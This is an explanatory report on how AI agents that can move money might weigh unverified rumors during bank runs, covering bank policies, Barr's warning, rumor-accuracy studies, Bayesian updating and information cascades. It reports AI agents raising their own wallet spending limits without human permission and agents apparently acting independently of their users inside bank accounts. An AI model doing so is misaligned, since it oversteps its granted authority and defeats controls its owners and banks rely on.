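# How AI Agents Should Weigh Unverified Rumors During Financial Panics

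## AI agents that read the news and can move money

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with tools that let it act. A chatbot can answer a question about a bank, while an agent can also look up a company's balance there, write to the company's treasurer and order a transfer. An agent's user is the person or company it acts for.

An AI agent runs in a loop. A program gives the model a text containing the user's instructions and whatever the tools have fetched, which may include emails, headlines, social media posts and group chat messages. The model continues the text. If the continuation takes the form of a command, such as one to send money from one account to another, the program carries it out, adds the result to the text and gives it all back to the model. Developers usually mark which words come from the user and which from a tool, but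 a stranger's chat message and an official notice from the bank both arrive as fetched text, so the model has to judge from their content and origin how much weight to give each.

Some of what an agent fetches will be rumor, meaning unconfirmed claims in circulation that may be true or false. Human depositors have the same problem. According to *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), depositors in modern runs learn of trouble from official announcements, private contacts and social channels, and what people pass along in those channels changes as the run proceeds. An agent can follow all of these sources at once, at any hour.

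### Deposits, runs and a company with $750,000

Bank customers may withdraw their deposits at any time, but the bank lends much of that money out for years and keeps enough cash for an ordinary day. In a bank run, many depositors withdraw at once because they fear the bank will fail. Deposit insurance exists largely to remove that fear. In the United States, the government's Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation generally repays a depositor up to $250,000 per bank if the bank fails. Any amount above that limit is an uninsured deposit, which is repaid from the sale of the failed bank's assets. The depositor may recover all or only part of it, and repayment can take months or years.

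A stablecoin is a digital token designed to trade at a fixed price, usually one dollar. The issuer typically holds reserves, such as government bonds and bank deposits, and promises to exchange tokens for dollars. When holders doubt the reserves, they sell, and the price may fall below the fixed price, which is called a de-peg. US deposit insurance does not cover holders' losses from a de-peg.

Suppose a company keeps $750,000 at a regional bank. Insurance covers $250,000, so $500,000 is uninsured. The company has authorized its agent to make payments from the account, and the agent also reads a few group chats where people in the trade swap news. Someone posts in one of the chats that the bank has frozen withdrawals.

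The agent could transfer everything, or only the uninsured part. It could also alert the treasurer, look for a notice from the bank, try a small payment as a test, or carry on with its other work. If the message is literally true, a transfer is already too late, because the bank will refuse the order. Moving the money helps only if the bank is in trouble, as the message implies, but is still paying. If nothing is wrong with the bank, the company has paid for an unnecessary transfer and may have missed a payroll run that draws on the old account.

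### What banks had found by late 2026

Agents that can move money are already on the market. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that the brokerage Robinhood launched agentic trading and an agentic credit card in May 2026, and that Mastercard's Agent Pay lets approved agents make card transactions. Agents can also pay with stablecoins. Charles (2026), in *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*, reports that AI bots have made more than 138 million transactions through x402, a payment protocol from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

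Agents also get into accounts through access that institutions built for people, not for agents. *Scoop*, an October 2026 report for the news site Axios (Mills, 2026), described major US banks detecting unauthorized third-party agents inside customer accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent a username and password, which breaks most banks' rules even when the customer consents. In other cases, some banks had tracked agents phoning call centers or taking actions that appeared to be independent of any instruction from the user.

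That last finding needs some caution because it comes from people whom Mills does not name, and who also said that many banks cannot tell whether a user directed an agent's activity. Such a bank can't be sure that an agent acted without a user's direction. Morgan Stanley, one of the banks in the story, said through a spokesperson that it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". That denial doesn't cover agents that log in with their owners' permission, which are not rogue even though the bank considers them unauthorized. Mills's sources also said that Morgan Stanley had begun to block third-party agents.

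It was not alone. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, sets out the positions of three other large banks:

- Citi does not let third-party agents log into customer accounts or carry out transactions on its digital platforms. Customers can still give some outside providers read-only access.
- Bank of America is limiting agents' access to consumer deposits until it has settled who is liable for a payment that an AI authorizes. It wants a human to approve money leaving an account.
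- JPMorgan Chase said it would block agents from client accounts.

According to Mills, most banks are moving toward read-only access, which lets an agent see a balance but not move money. They already grant it to budgeting apps such as Quicken. An agent with read-only access can respond to a rumor only by telling someone. The agent of the company in the example can also make payments. Much of what the banks have announced concerns consumers, so it does not settle what a business may arrange for its own account.

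The banks also have a commercial motive. Albu notes that the restrictions came as lenders were telling regulators that agents could move idle deposits, which are profitable for banks, into products with higher yields. But the liability problem is real. In November, PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reported that the bank holds customers responsible for what their agents do with their money. Under that rule, a company whose agent empties an account because of a false message must bear the loss itself.

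### Barr's warning

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave the best-known official statement of the danger on 16 November 2026. In *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, a speech to a conference on AI in finance, Barr (2026) argued that agents may speed up withdrawals from a bank under stress. Customers once had to make each transfer themselves, but agents could, in the words that Charles quotes, "instantaneously detect yield differentials or stability signals" and move the money on their own, so a run might unfold in minutes.

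Minutes matter because a bank that is losing deposits needs longer than that to sell assets or borrow against them, and its supervisors need longer to decide whether to support it or close it. Silicon Valley Bank's failure in March 2023 showed how little time banks and supervisors already have when people can withdraw deposits by phone or laptop.

Barr was describing a possibility, using "may" and "could". Barr's more modest factual claim was that major banks had found agents attempting actions in retail accounts and could not verify that the customer had consented or that the action matched the customer's instructions. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) also reports Barr's remark that autonomous trading with generative AI was not yet widespread.

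In the speech, Barr asked for several safeguards. Strict authentication would let a bank know whose agent it is dealing with. Explicit consent for specific actions would mean that the company's treasurer approves a particular $500,000 transfer, rather than relying on a general approval given months earlier. Technical controls, such as a daily cap, would limit what an agent can do. Barr also asked for constraints on agents based on both rules and values.

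A spending cap works only if the agent can't raise it. Charles reports that nine out of ten AI models were able to raise their own spending limits on wallets from Circle, a stablecoin company, without human permission. Authentication helps against thieves but not in the group chat case, where the company's agent is who it claims to be and has every permission it needs. If it empties the account over a false message, it has failed in judgment. Requiring human consent for each transfer would add a check but cause some delay, and the human may know no more about the bank than the agent does. Of Barr's safeguards, only the constraints on the agent's own conduct bear directly on how it should treat a doubtful report.

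### Is an agent-driven run likely?

The phrase "agentic bank run" owes much of its currency to Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. In late September 2026 Slok published Apollo's *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?*, a short note about assistants such as Muse, from Meta, the owner of Facebook. The national average rate on checking accounts is 0.1%. Muse and its rivals could soon sweep household cash automatically into accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5.0%. If every household did this, Slok warned, banks could lose a large part of the cheap deposits from which they lend, and that would be a problem for the whole financial system. (The warning is in a Chinese-language account of the note, 金融界's *“智能体银行挤兑”要来了？* (2026).)

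Some bankers and their advisers doubt that Muse or any other agent will move all consumers' deposits out of their banks any time soon. The experts in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) point to technical hurdles and depositors' inertia. Banks raised those hurdles in the weeks after the article by tightening their own restrictions. Inertia is also a strong reason for doubt. People have left money in accounts paying 0.1% for years with better offers a few taps away, and someone who never got round to switching accounts may never get round to authorizing an agent to do it.

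One reply is that an agent needs to overcome its owner's inertia only once, and after that it can check rates every day. Mukherjee (2026), in *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money*, agrees, holding that lenders can no longer profit from customers' inertia. Vigna (2026), in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, takes a middle position, that Slok may be premature, though not by much.

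Crosman's experts seem right that consumers' deposits won't all leave soon, but a bank run can start with a small number of customers who hold large uninsured balances. These are mostly businesses and wealthy people, who watch their money more closely than the average household and have more reason to give an agent the job. If a regional bank's fifty largest depositors all have agents reading the same chat, the inertia of customers with $4,000 in checking would do little to protect it (both figures are illustrative). None of these reports describes an actual agent-driven run, so the likelihood of one remains a matter of opinion. The company's agent needs a way to handle the message whichever side is right.

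### Chasing interest and fleeing failure

Slok describes households that move their cash because another account pays more, while Barr's phrase covers both that motive ("yield differentials") and a second one ("stability signals"). The two motives have little in common as problems of judgment, but acting on either takes deposits out of a bank, and an agent with authority to move cash to a better rate also has all the authority it needs to join a run.

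An interest rate is easy to check because the bank that offers it publishes it. Waiting also costs little. On Slok's rates, moving the company's whole $750,000 out of an account that pays 0.1% would earn an extra $24,000 to $36,750 a year, or about $66 to $101 a day. (These sums are illustrative; Slok's rates are for households.) An agent that spends three days checking that the offer is genuine therefore costs the company about $300 at most. The wider damage also builds more slowly. *The Agentic Bank Run is coming for banking's cheapest money* (Beliūnas, 2026) argues that Muse threatens banks' profits long before it threatens their deposits, because most of the cash stays in the banking system and moves to banks that pay more.

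A company that is considering a withdrawal out of fear wants to know the bank's fundamentals, meaning its true financial condition apart from what people believe about it. The company can't see these directly, and a message in a group chat is at best indirect evidence of them. If it spends three days checking, it might lose access to $500,000. Other depositors' withdrawals matter too, because a bank that could have paid everyone given time may be unable to pay everyone today. A research bulletin from the European Central Bank on experiments with simulated AI investors attributes large outflows to investors' worries about fundamentals, the actions of other investors, or both. Moving money to get a better savings rate elsewhere raises none of these difficulties. From here on, this report covers withdrawals made out of fear, although the two motives can be hard to separate because a bank in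 trouble sometimes offers unusually high rates to keep its depositors.

The company's agent has to judge how probable it is that the bank is in trouble, given a single unconfirmed line in a group chat. It also has to decide what to do at that probability, with $500,000 exposed and the treasurer perhaps in a meeting. Even if it thinks the rumor is probably false, it may be right to move the uninsured money if the transfer costs little and the bank's failure would put the company out of business. But if its user never gave it the authority to make that decision alone, it has to leave the money where it is, even when it thinks the rumor is probably true.

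## What a rumor is and how often rumors prove true

The unconfirmed message in the company's group chat is a rumor whether or not it is true. DiFonzo and Bordia (2007), in *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, define rumors as "unverified and instrumentally relevant information statements in circulation". In plainer words, a rumor asserts something, people pass it on, they think they can use it, and the evidence for it is weak. Several other terms are easy to confuse with it:

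- Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the sender believes or intends.
- Disinformation is false information that someone spreads in order to deceive.
- A leak is a disclosure by someone who has access to confidential information and no permission to release it.
- A news report is a claim that a journalist has, at least in principle, checked before publishing it.

These terms overlap because they sort claims by different properties. If a bank employee posts the message, it is a leak, but it is also a rumor to everyone in the chat who can't tell whether the author works at the bank. It stops being a rumor when the bank posts a notice confirming the freeze. An agent reading the message can see at once that it is unconfirmed, but the agent would have to know already that it is false to call it misinformation.

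News reports can carry rumors too. DiFonzo and Bordia recall that after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, news media reported killings and chaos in New Orleans as fact, based on statements by the mayor and the police chief that later proved unsubstantiated. Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2015) found in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* that news organizations on Twitter tried to post well-grounded statements with evidence, but these often turned out to be unverified and started false rumors. So an agent that finds a headline about a bank still has to check what the report is based on.

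### Why people start and pass on rumors

In the 1940s the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed that the amount of rumor in circulation depends on how important the subject is to people multiplied by how ambiguous the evidence is, so there should be no rumor if either is zero. A regional bank under stress scores high on both. A company with $500,000 in uninsured deposits there cares a great deal whether the bank survives, and it can't inspect the bank's loans. The formula doesn't account for whether a rumor is true, so a sound bank whose accounts are hard for outsiders to read may attract as much rumor as a failing one.

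The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani called rumors "improvised news" in 1966, because people produce them when official sources are absent or distrusted. DiFonzo and Bordia likewise describe rumor as collective sense-making, in which people who can't explain a situation alone propose and discuss explanations together. In the week after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, some people said the Allies had sprayed a fine mist of gasoline over the city. Others said, correctly, that the bomb had released energy by splitting small particles.

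In a 1955 experiment at a girls' school, Schachter and Burdick tested how uncertainty affects the spread of rumors. They planted a rumor that someone had stolen examination papers, and for some pupils they also staged an event in which a girl was called out of class without explanation. Bordia and DiFonzo report in *Rumors during organizational change* that pupils who saw the staged event passed on the rumor at nearly twice the rate of the others, even though the event gave them no information about the examination papers. An hour-long outage of a bank's app might similarly make its depositors more likely to pass on rumors.

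People also pass on rumors to please a friend, to look well informed or to take revenge on an employer. They may even act on a rumor they don't believe, because acting seems safer. So if three people in the chat forward the message, they may not have judged it to be true.

### Three estimates of accuracy

The most careful count of how often financial rumors prove true covers company takeovers. Ahern and Sosyura (2015), in *Rumor Has It*, searched newspapers for rumors published from 2000 to 2011 that one firm would buy another, and traced each to the first article that reported it. They counted a rumor as accurate if the target received a public bid within a year, whether or not the deal went through. Of the 501 rumors they found, 33.3% were accurate. Only 15.8% came true within a month, and 8.4% came true within a month and also named the right bidder.

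Investors believed these rumors somewhat too readily. The average target's share price rose 4.3% more than the market on the day of the article, then gave back 1.4% over the next ten days. Investors had some ability to tell true rumors from false ones, since the rise was nearly 7% for rumors that came true and 3.0% for the rest. But they missed some clues in the articles. Rumors were less likely to come true if they were about famous companies or if the article was full of words such as "maybe" and "appears". They were more likely to come true if the article gave a specific price, discussed possible bidders or reported that talks were at an advanced stage.

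Workplace rumors appear to prove true far more often. DiFonzo and Bordia surveyed employees and interviewed public relations professionals about rumors from their own experience. *The Truth about Rumors and Why We Believe Them*, from the Rochester Institute of Technology, reports that they found workplace rumors to be about 95% accurate. I would not rely on that number, because it depends on memory, and rumors that didn't come true are easy to forget.

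Workplace rumors should nevertheless be fairly accurate, because employees badly want to know whether they will lose their jobs and can often ask someone who knows. DiFonzo's encyclopedia entry *Rumors* describes soldiers in the Second World War who could check rumors with their officers, and whose rumors were highly accurate. Rumors after natural disasters, when checking is hard, tend to be false. *Corporate rumor activity, belief and accuracy*, DiFonzo and Bordia's survey of corporate communications chiefs and heads of public relations firms, also found evidence that more discussion of a rumor made it more accurate. Depositors also badly want to know the truth but mostly can't check, so a long discussion in a group chat may not make their rumors more accurate.

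In a study of breaking news, Zubiaga and colleagues had journalists follow nine events on Twitter, including a shooting in Ottawa and the Germanwings plane crash. Of 330 conversations about rumors, 159 concerned rumors that proved true, 68 concerned false ones and 103 concerned rumors that remained unverified. So 48% of the conversations concerned true rumors, or 70% excluding the unverified ones.

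Estimates of how often rumors prove true range from 8.4% to 95%, and they can't be reduced to one base rate for bank rumors. Each study sampled different rumors: those that editors chose to print, that employees remembered, or that Twitter users shared heavily enough for the researchers to notice. The studies also judged truth differently. "The bank is in trouble" could count as accurate if the bank reports a loss within a year, but the company wants to know whether the bank will fail this week. Unlike a rumor about a plane crash, a bank rumor can also help cause the failure it predicts.

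### From 1 in 1,000 to 5.7%

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability in light of evidence. It separates two factors that an accuracy rate combines: how likely the bank was to fail before the message appeared, and how much more often such messages appear when a bank is failing than when it is not.

The answer to the first question is the prior, the probability before the new evidence. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000 that the bank fails this week. The answer to the second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose that such a rumor appears with probability 60% if the bank is failing and 1% if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 60% ÷ 1% = 60. (All of these figures are illustrative, as are the other probabilities for this bank below.)

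The rule is simplest with odds. A probability of 1 in 1,000 is the same as odds of 1 to 999, one chance of failure against 999 chances of survival. Then:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

1/999 × 60 = 60/999

The posterior is the probability after the evidence. Posterior odds of 60 to 999 give a posterior of 60 / (60 + 999), or about 5.7%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Imagine 100,000 banks like this one. In a given week, 100 are failing, and such a rumor spreads about 60 of those. The other 99,900 are sound, but such a rumor also spreads about 1% of them, or 999. An agent that sees the rumor is therefore looking at one of 1,059 banks, 60 of which are failing.

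So the message is strong evidence, because it makes failure nearly 57 times as probable as before, but the bank is probably not failing. An agent would be wrong either to ignore the message because it is unconfirmed or to treat it as an established fact. Whether to move the money at a 5.7% chance of failure depends on the costs of moving it unnecessarily and of leaving it in a bank that fails.

The inputs are rough, so it helps to see how the answer changes with them:

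| Prior | Rumor appears if failing | Rumor appears if sound | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 60% | 1% | 5.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60% | 5% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60% | 0.1% | 38% |
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 1% | 38% |

The hardest input to estimate is how often sound banks attract such a rumor. An agent that follows fifty chats will also see more false alarms than one that follows two, so it should give less weight to a single alarming message, unless it knows that the chat where the message appeared is usually quiet.

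More fundamentally, accuracy rates don't carry over because they depend on how likely the event was before the rumor. In the last row of the table, the chat is as reliable as in the first row, but the bank is ten times as likely to fail, perhaps because it has just reported heavy losses. Rumors about banks like that would prove true 38% of the time, compared with 5.7% for ordinary banks. The 33.3% for merger rumors likewise depends on the prior probability of a merger for takeover targets.

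### Does a fast rumor deserve less belief?

An agent can easily measure how fast a claim is spreading, and many people have heard that lies travel faster than the truth. The main source for this is *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), which examined claims that six fact-checking organizations had judged true or false. It traced about 126,000 trees of retweets between 2006 and 2017, each starting from one original tweet. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. People were 70% more likely to retweet a false claim than a true one, even after adjustment for the original posters' followers, activity and account age. Bots sped up true and false claims equally.

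False claims also spread more broadly and in longer chains than true ones. The chains were longer mainly because false claims reached more people, and claims that reach more people tend to have longer chains. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), Juul and Ugander reanalyzed the same data and compared true and false claims that had reached the same number of people. The differences in shape almost disappeared, so once the size of the spread is known, its shape adds little evidence about whether a claim is false.

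A more infectious disease causes large outbreaks more often. But in the simple epidemic models that Juul presents in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, among outbreaks with exactly 100 cases, every pattern of who infected whom is as probable for a mildly infectious strain as for a highly infectious one. If rumors behave the same way, an agent that knows how many people have shared a claim learns nothing more about whether the claim is true from knowing whether they got it from one popular account or through a long chain of friends.

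How fast a rumor spreads could still be some evidence of whether it is true. In *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023), false content on Chilean Twitter reached 3,000 users in two hours, while true content took six. If the agent takes the 70% figure at face value, seeing one person share the message has a likelihood ratio of 1.7 in favor of falsehood, which would lower the estimated chance of failure from 5.7% to about 3.4%.

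Even this small adjustment is probably too large for a bank rumor. Vosoughi and colleagues found that false claims were more novel than true ones and surprised people more, and they suggest that people are more likely to share novel things. But a true report that a bank has frozen withdrawals is also novel and surprising. The agent has to compare true and false reports of the same alarming event, and the gap between these should be smaller than the gap between true and false fact-checked claims in general. That gap was already smaller for financial claims than for political ones.

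A false rumor may also spread slowly because someone has already corrected it. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* reports that posts drew much less engagement once users had attached a correcting note. The measurements of spread are open to dispute too. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) points out that researchers can't observe who got a post from whom and have to infer it. In its case studies, the method of inference changed which users appeared influential.

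### What the passing hours reveal

How long a rumor stays unresolved is a more useful clue to whether it is true. Zubiaga and colleagues measured the delay between the first tweet of a rumor and the tweet that settled it. The median was about 2 hours for true rumors and over 14 hours for false ones, and the vast majority of true rumors were settled within 5 hours. This is probably because real events leave evidence, such as photographs and official statements, while it takes longer to establish that something has not happened.

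Suppose that within five hours, 80% of true bank rumors are confirmed and 30% of false ones are convincingly refuted. That leaves 20% of true rumors and 70% of false ones unresolved, a likelihood ratio of 2/7. If a rumor is still unresolved after five hours, the chance of failure falls from 5.7% to about 1.7%, even though nobody has posted anything new.

How far this applies depends on what the rumor claims. If "The bank has frozen withdrawals" is true, confirmation should come quickly, because thousands of customers would discover the freeze. But "The bank is insolvent" could be true for weeks before any outsider could prove it, so five hours without confirmation would be little evidence that it is false. The researchers' figures also leave out many cases, because they could find a tweet that settled the question for only 129 of the 227 rumors that proved true or false.

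Other people's reactions in those first hours are a poor guide to whether a rumor is true. Zubiaga and colleagues found that users tended to support every unverified rumor, whether it later proved true or false. They also cite a study of three false rumors after the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, in which supporting tweets outnumbered opposing ones by 44 to 1, 18 to 1 and 5 to 1. An agent that treated this agreement as confirmation would have accepted all three rumors.

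### A denial, a silence, an insider and a screenshot

Suppose the agent has counted the original message and puts the chance of failure at 5.7%. If something else happens, the agent needs a new likelihood ratio for it. The percentages below are for banks that already face such a rumor, and each row starts again from 5.7%.

| New evidence | If the bank is failing | If it is sound | Likelihood ratio | Chance of failure |
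|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank denies the rumor within a day | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 3.8% |
| The bank does not respond within a day | 40% | 10% | 4 | 19% |
| Someone posts a screenshot of a failed transfer | 90% | 45% | 2 | 11% |

A denial should reassure the agent only a little, because a failing bank also has every reason to issue a persuasive one. Denials do change beliefs. In a study that Allport and Postman published in 1947, 69% of a group of students believed that US losses at Pearl Harbor were greater than the government had stated. After President Roosevelt spoke on the matter, 46% of a similar group believed this. But these figures measure how far a statement changes belief, not whether it is true.

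A denial can be stronger evidence if customers can check it. A failing bank can easily say "We remain well capitalized," but a bank that has stopped paying is less likely to say "Withdrawals are open and wires are going out as usual," because any customer can test that within minutes. Even the second denial is evidence only against a freeze on withdrawals, since a bank that is paying everyone today could still run out of money tomorrow.

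If sound banks deny such rumors more often than failing ones do, then **silence** counts against a bank. How much it counts depends on how long the agent has waited and whether the bank normally responds to rumors. Ten minutes after a message at midnight, neither a sound bank nor a failing one would have replied, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Some organizations rarely comment on anything. In Ahern and Sosyura's sample, the target declined to comment on 46% of the merger rumors. Silence is stronger evidence where organizations are required to reply, as under the Chinese policy on market rumors that *Rumor and Clarification* examines.

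If the original anonymous message begins "I work there", the agent has already counted the claim to be an insider as part of the evidence, and multiplying by a second likelihood ratio would count it twice. The agent should instead go back to the prior and ask how often a message with this claim appears. If it appears for 20% of failing banks and 0.2% of sound ones, the likelihood ratio is 100 and the posterior is 9.1%.

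Anonymity alone hardly separates true rumors from false ones. Anonymous sources supplied 92% of the merger rumors, yet a third of all the merger rumors came true. Wording is also an unreliable clue outside the setting where it was studied. In newspapers, hedged language was associated with false rumors. In workplaces, according to Bordia and DiFonzo, people trying to find out the facts are more likely to add "I'm not sure about this", and their rumors tend to be more accurate, while people with other motives may state a rumor as fact. A better clue would be a detail that an outsider could not know and that the agent can check, such as the text of an internal notice that the bank publishes an hour later.

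**A screenshot of a failed transfer** is weak evidence that a bank is in trouble, because anyone can fake one, and a genuine one may only show a mistyped account number or a daily limit. A bank with 100,000 customers may reject some payments on any ordinary day. Once the rumor is out, a customer whose payment was rejected posts a picture, while most of the thousands whose payments went through post nothing. The agent therefore has to take into account that somebody could quite likely post such a picture even if the bank were sound.

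A small test payment from the company's own account avoids this problem, because the agent sees the result whether the payment succeeds or fails. If such a payment fails at 20% of failing banks and, in normal times, 1% of sound ones, the likelihood ratio seems to be 20, and a failed test would raise the chance that the bank is failing from 5.7% to about 55%.

But a rumor is circulating, and a technical outage may have started it. If a fifth of sound banks facing such a rumor are having an outage, test payments fail about as often across that whole group of sound banks as they do at failing banks. The likelihood ratio then drops to roughly 1, and the chance of failure stays near 5.7%. The agent can multiply the ratios only if it calculates each one given the earlier evidence, and here a single outage could explain both the message and the failed payment.

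## When many reports come from one source

An hour after the original message, the company's agent may find a dozen posts about frozen withdrawals. It has to work out whether the posts come from independent sources or all repeat the same one, in which case they count as one piece of evidence.

Reports are independent, and each adds evidence, if their errors do not come from a shared origin. If a bank refuses wires from two customers in different cities, their reports are independent as long as no single technical fault could explain both refusals. Two strangers who repeat the same anonymous post are not independent sources, because both repeat any error in it. More precisely, two reports are independent if, among failing banks and also among sound ones, the presence of one report does not make the other more likely. The agent can multiply their likelihood ratios without adjustment only if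 this condition holds.

### From 5.7% to 78% on a copied post

The original message raised the chance that the bank is failing from 1 in 1,000 to 5.7%. Suppose the same claim now turns up in another chat, and the agent gives it the same likelihood ratio of 60 (the figures are again illustrative):

60/999 × 60 = 3,600/999

The posterior is 3,600 / (3,600 + 999), or about 78%. A third post would raise it to 99.5%. This is correct if the posts are independent, because sound banks seldom attract two such reports by coincidence.

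But suppose the second person had only forwarded the first message. People forward alarming messages about sound banks as well as failing ones. Of the 1,059 banks that face the rumor, 60 are failing and 999 are sound. If somebody forwards the message for 70% of the banks in each group, that leaves 42 failing banks and 699 sound ones, and the chance of failure is still 5.7%.

Often the agent can't tell whether another post is a forwarded copy or an independent report. Suppose that somebody forwards the original message half the time, whether or not the bank is failing, and that an independent second report appears for 60% of failing banks and 1% of sound ones. At least one more post then appears for 80% of failing banks and 50.5% of sound ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.6.

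| Origin of the second post | Likelihood ratio | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Independent report | 60 | 78% |
| Forwarded copy | 1 | 5.7% |
| Unknown | 1.6 | 8.7% |

A second post of unknown origin adds very little evidence here because copies are so common. The agent would learn far more by finding out where that post came from than by finding a third one like it.

### People count copies twice

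People treat copied reports as independent evidence even when they can see the copying. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2013) paid participants, mostly students in Bonn, to guess a hidden number from the estimates of four equally reliable computers. One group saw the estimates separately. In one round they were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess was the average, 7.75. The other group saw the first computer's 12, followed by 10.5, 11 and 6, which were the averages of that 12 with each of the other three estimates.

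Participants in the second group could recover the original estimates, because they had a diagram of who had seen what and had answered practice questions about it. For example, if 10.5 is the average of 12 and another estimate, that estimate is 9. Anyone who simply averaged the four numbers on the screen would have counted the 12 several times and answered 9.88. The median guess was 7.95 in the group with separate estimates and 9.2 in the group with overlapping ones.

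Tripling the reward for accuracy made no difference. In the 2019 version of their study, Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant from 0 (fully corrected for the overlap) to 1 (ignored it). The median score was 0.68 with overlapping reports, but 0 in a simpler version of the task. Many people can therefore correct for an overlap, but fail to do so when they have a lot to keep track of, as they would in a busy group chat.

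The first computer is like a press agency whose story several newspapers print, each adding a little information of its own. In a more direct test, the 2013 study gave participants two newspaper articles with overlapping forecasts of German economic growth, and they again counted the shared part twice. In an experimental market, the same error pushed prices too high or too low, depending on whether the repeated estimate was too high or too low.

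Discounting every overlapping report would be an unsafe remedy. Two reporters who share one source but have also made their own calls provide more evidence than one reporter. Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, found that people overvalued moderately or strongly correlated signals but undervalued weakly correlated ones.

### Why the third depositor ignores what she knows

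Copying is harder to detect when people copy a decision. Someone who writes "We've just moved our money out" in the chat may have learned something about the bank, or may have seen two other companies leave.

In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) imagines 100 people choosing in turn between two restaurants. Before anyone gets a tip, restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person then gets a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favor B, but the person with the only tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers that the first had a tip for A, which cancels out her own tip for B, so she goes by the 51% and also picks A. She would have picked A whatever her tip, so the people behind her learn nothing about her tip from her choice. Each of them is in the same position she was, so all 100 end up in A.

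*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gave a general account of such sequences. In a version of its simplest model with depositors, a bank is equally likely to be failing or sound, and each depositor has a private clue that is right two times in three. The depositors decide one after another, and each sees what the earlier ones did but not their clues. A depositor withdraws if failure seems more likely than not, and tosses a coin if the chances are even.

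- **Ann** has a bad clue about the bank and withdraws. Everyone can infer her clue from what she did.
- **Ben** also withdraws. Either he has a bad clue too, or he has a good one that canceled Ann's and his coin came up for withdrawing.
- **Carla** has a good clue. At a failing bank, Ann withdraws with probability 2/3 and Ben then follows with probability 5/6, which makes 5/9 for both. At a sound bank the probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3, which makes 2/9. The two withdrawals therefore have a likelihood ratio of 2.5 in favor of failure. Carla's good clue has a ratio of 1/2. Multiplying them gives 1.25, or a 56% chance that the bank is failing, so she withdraws.
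- **Dev** knows that Carla would have withdrawn with either clue. He learns nothing from her, which leaves him exactly where she was, and he withdraws too.

This is an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices and their actions no longer reveal their own information. Withdrawing is the better bet given what Carla knows, but no one behind her can learn of her good clue from that choice.

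Cascades start quickly in this model. The chance that none has begun after ten people is below 0.1%, no matter how weak the clues are. If each clue is right two times in three, the paper's formula gives a 29% chance of ending up in the wrong cascade. A depositor who looked only at her own clue would be wrong 33% of the time, so a long line of people all doing the same thing is barely more reliable than one person acting alone. A thousand depositors who told each other their clues would almost certainly have found the truth.

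The same arithmetic makes a cascade fragile. The evidence behind it is still only the 2.5 that came from Ann and Ben, however many people have joined. Suppose the bank publishes a reassuring figure that is slightly weaker evidence than one private clue, with a likelihood ratio of 0.55. The public evidence falls to about 1.4. A good clue halves that to 0.7, so the next depositor who has one leaves her money in the bank. Depositors are using their own clues again, which makes their choices informative to others. For clues that are right 75% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that the 1,000th person is in a correct cascade with probability 81% if no public news arrives, 86% if one item arrives on average, and 98% if ten do.

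A real run is harder to stop than a run in the model, which leaves out the fact that each withdrawal also reduces the bank's cash. The model still applies to what the agent can infer from the chat, where announcements from forty companies that they have left may reflect only what two of them knew.

### People also follow too little

Anderson and Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). Each participant privately saw a ball drawn from one of two urns, heard the earlier participants' guesses, and then guessed which urn was being used, earning money if correct. Cascades formed in most rounds where the early guesses made it rational to follow them.

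Later evidence suggests that people are more stubborn than the theory predicts. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments of this kind. When players would have done better to follow others against their own clue, most didn't. The average player gave up her own clue only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, though anything above even odds should have been enough. An earlier version of the paper reports that players in these situations earned 53% of what they could have, little better than if they had chosen at random.

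Researchers still disagree about how large this error is. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) objected in a comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* that Weizsäcker had estimated how reliable the clues were, even though the true values were known. They argued that this could make sensible choices look like mistakes.

Carla's odds were only 1.25 to 1, so the average player in her place would have trusted her own clue and stayed. That would have been slightly worse for her but better for everyone behind her, who would have learned that somebody had a good clue.

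The two errors are compatible. In the experiment with the computers, participants had no clue of their own, and they failed to notice that other people's reports overlapped. In the cascade games, participants had their own clue and relied on it too heavily. An agent can also err in both directions. If it treats a copy as an independent report, it puts the probability that the bank is failing at 78% when it should be 5.7%. If it dismisses an independent report as a copy, the two figures are reversed, and it leaves $500,000 in a bank that is probably failing.

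### What 168,480 agents did with a list of songs

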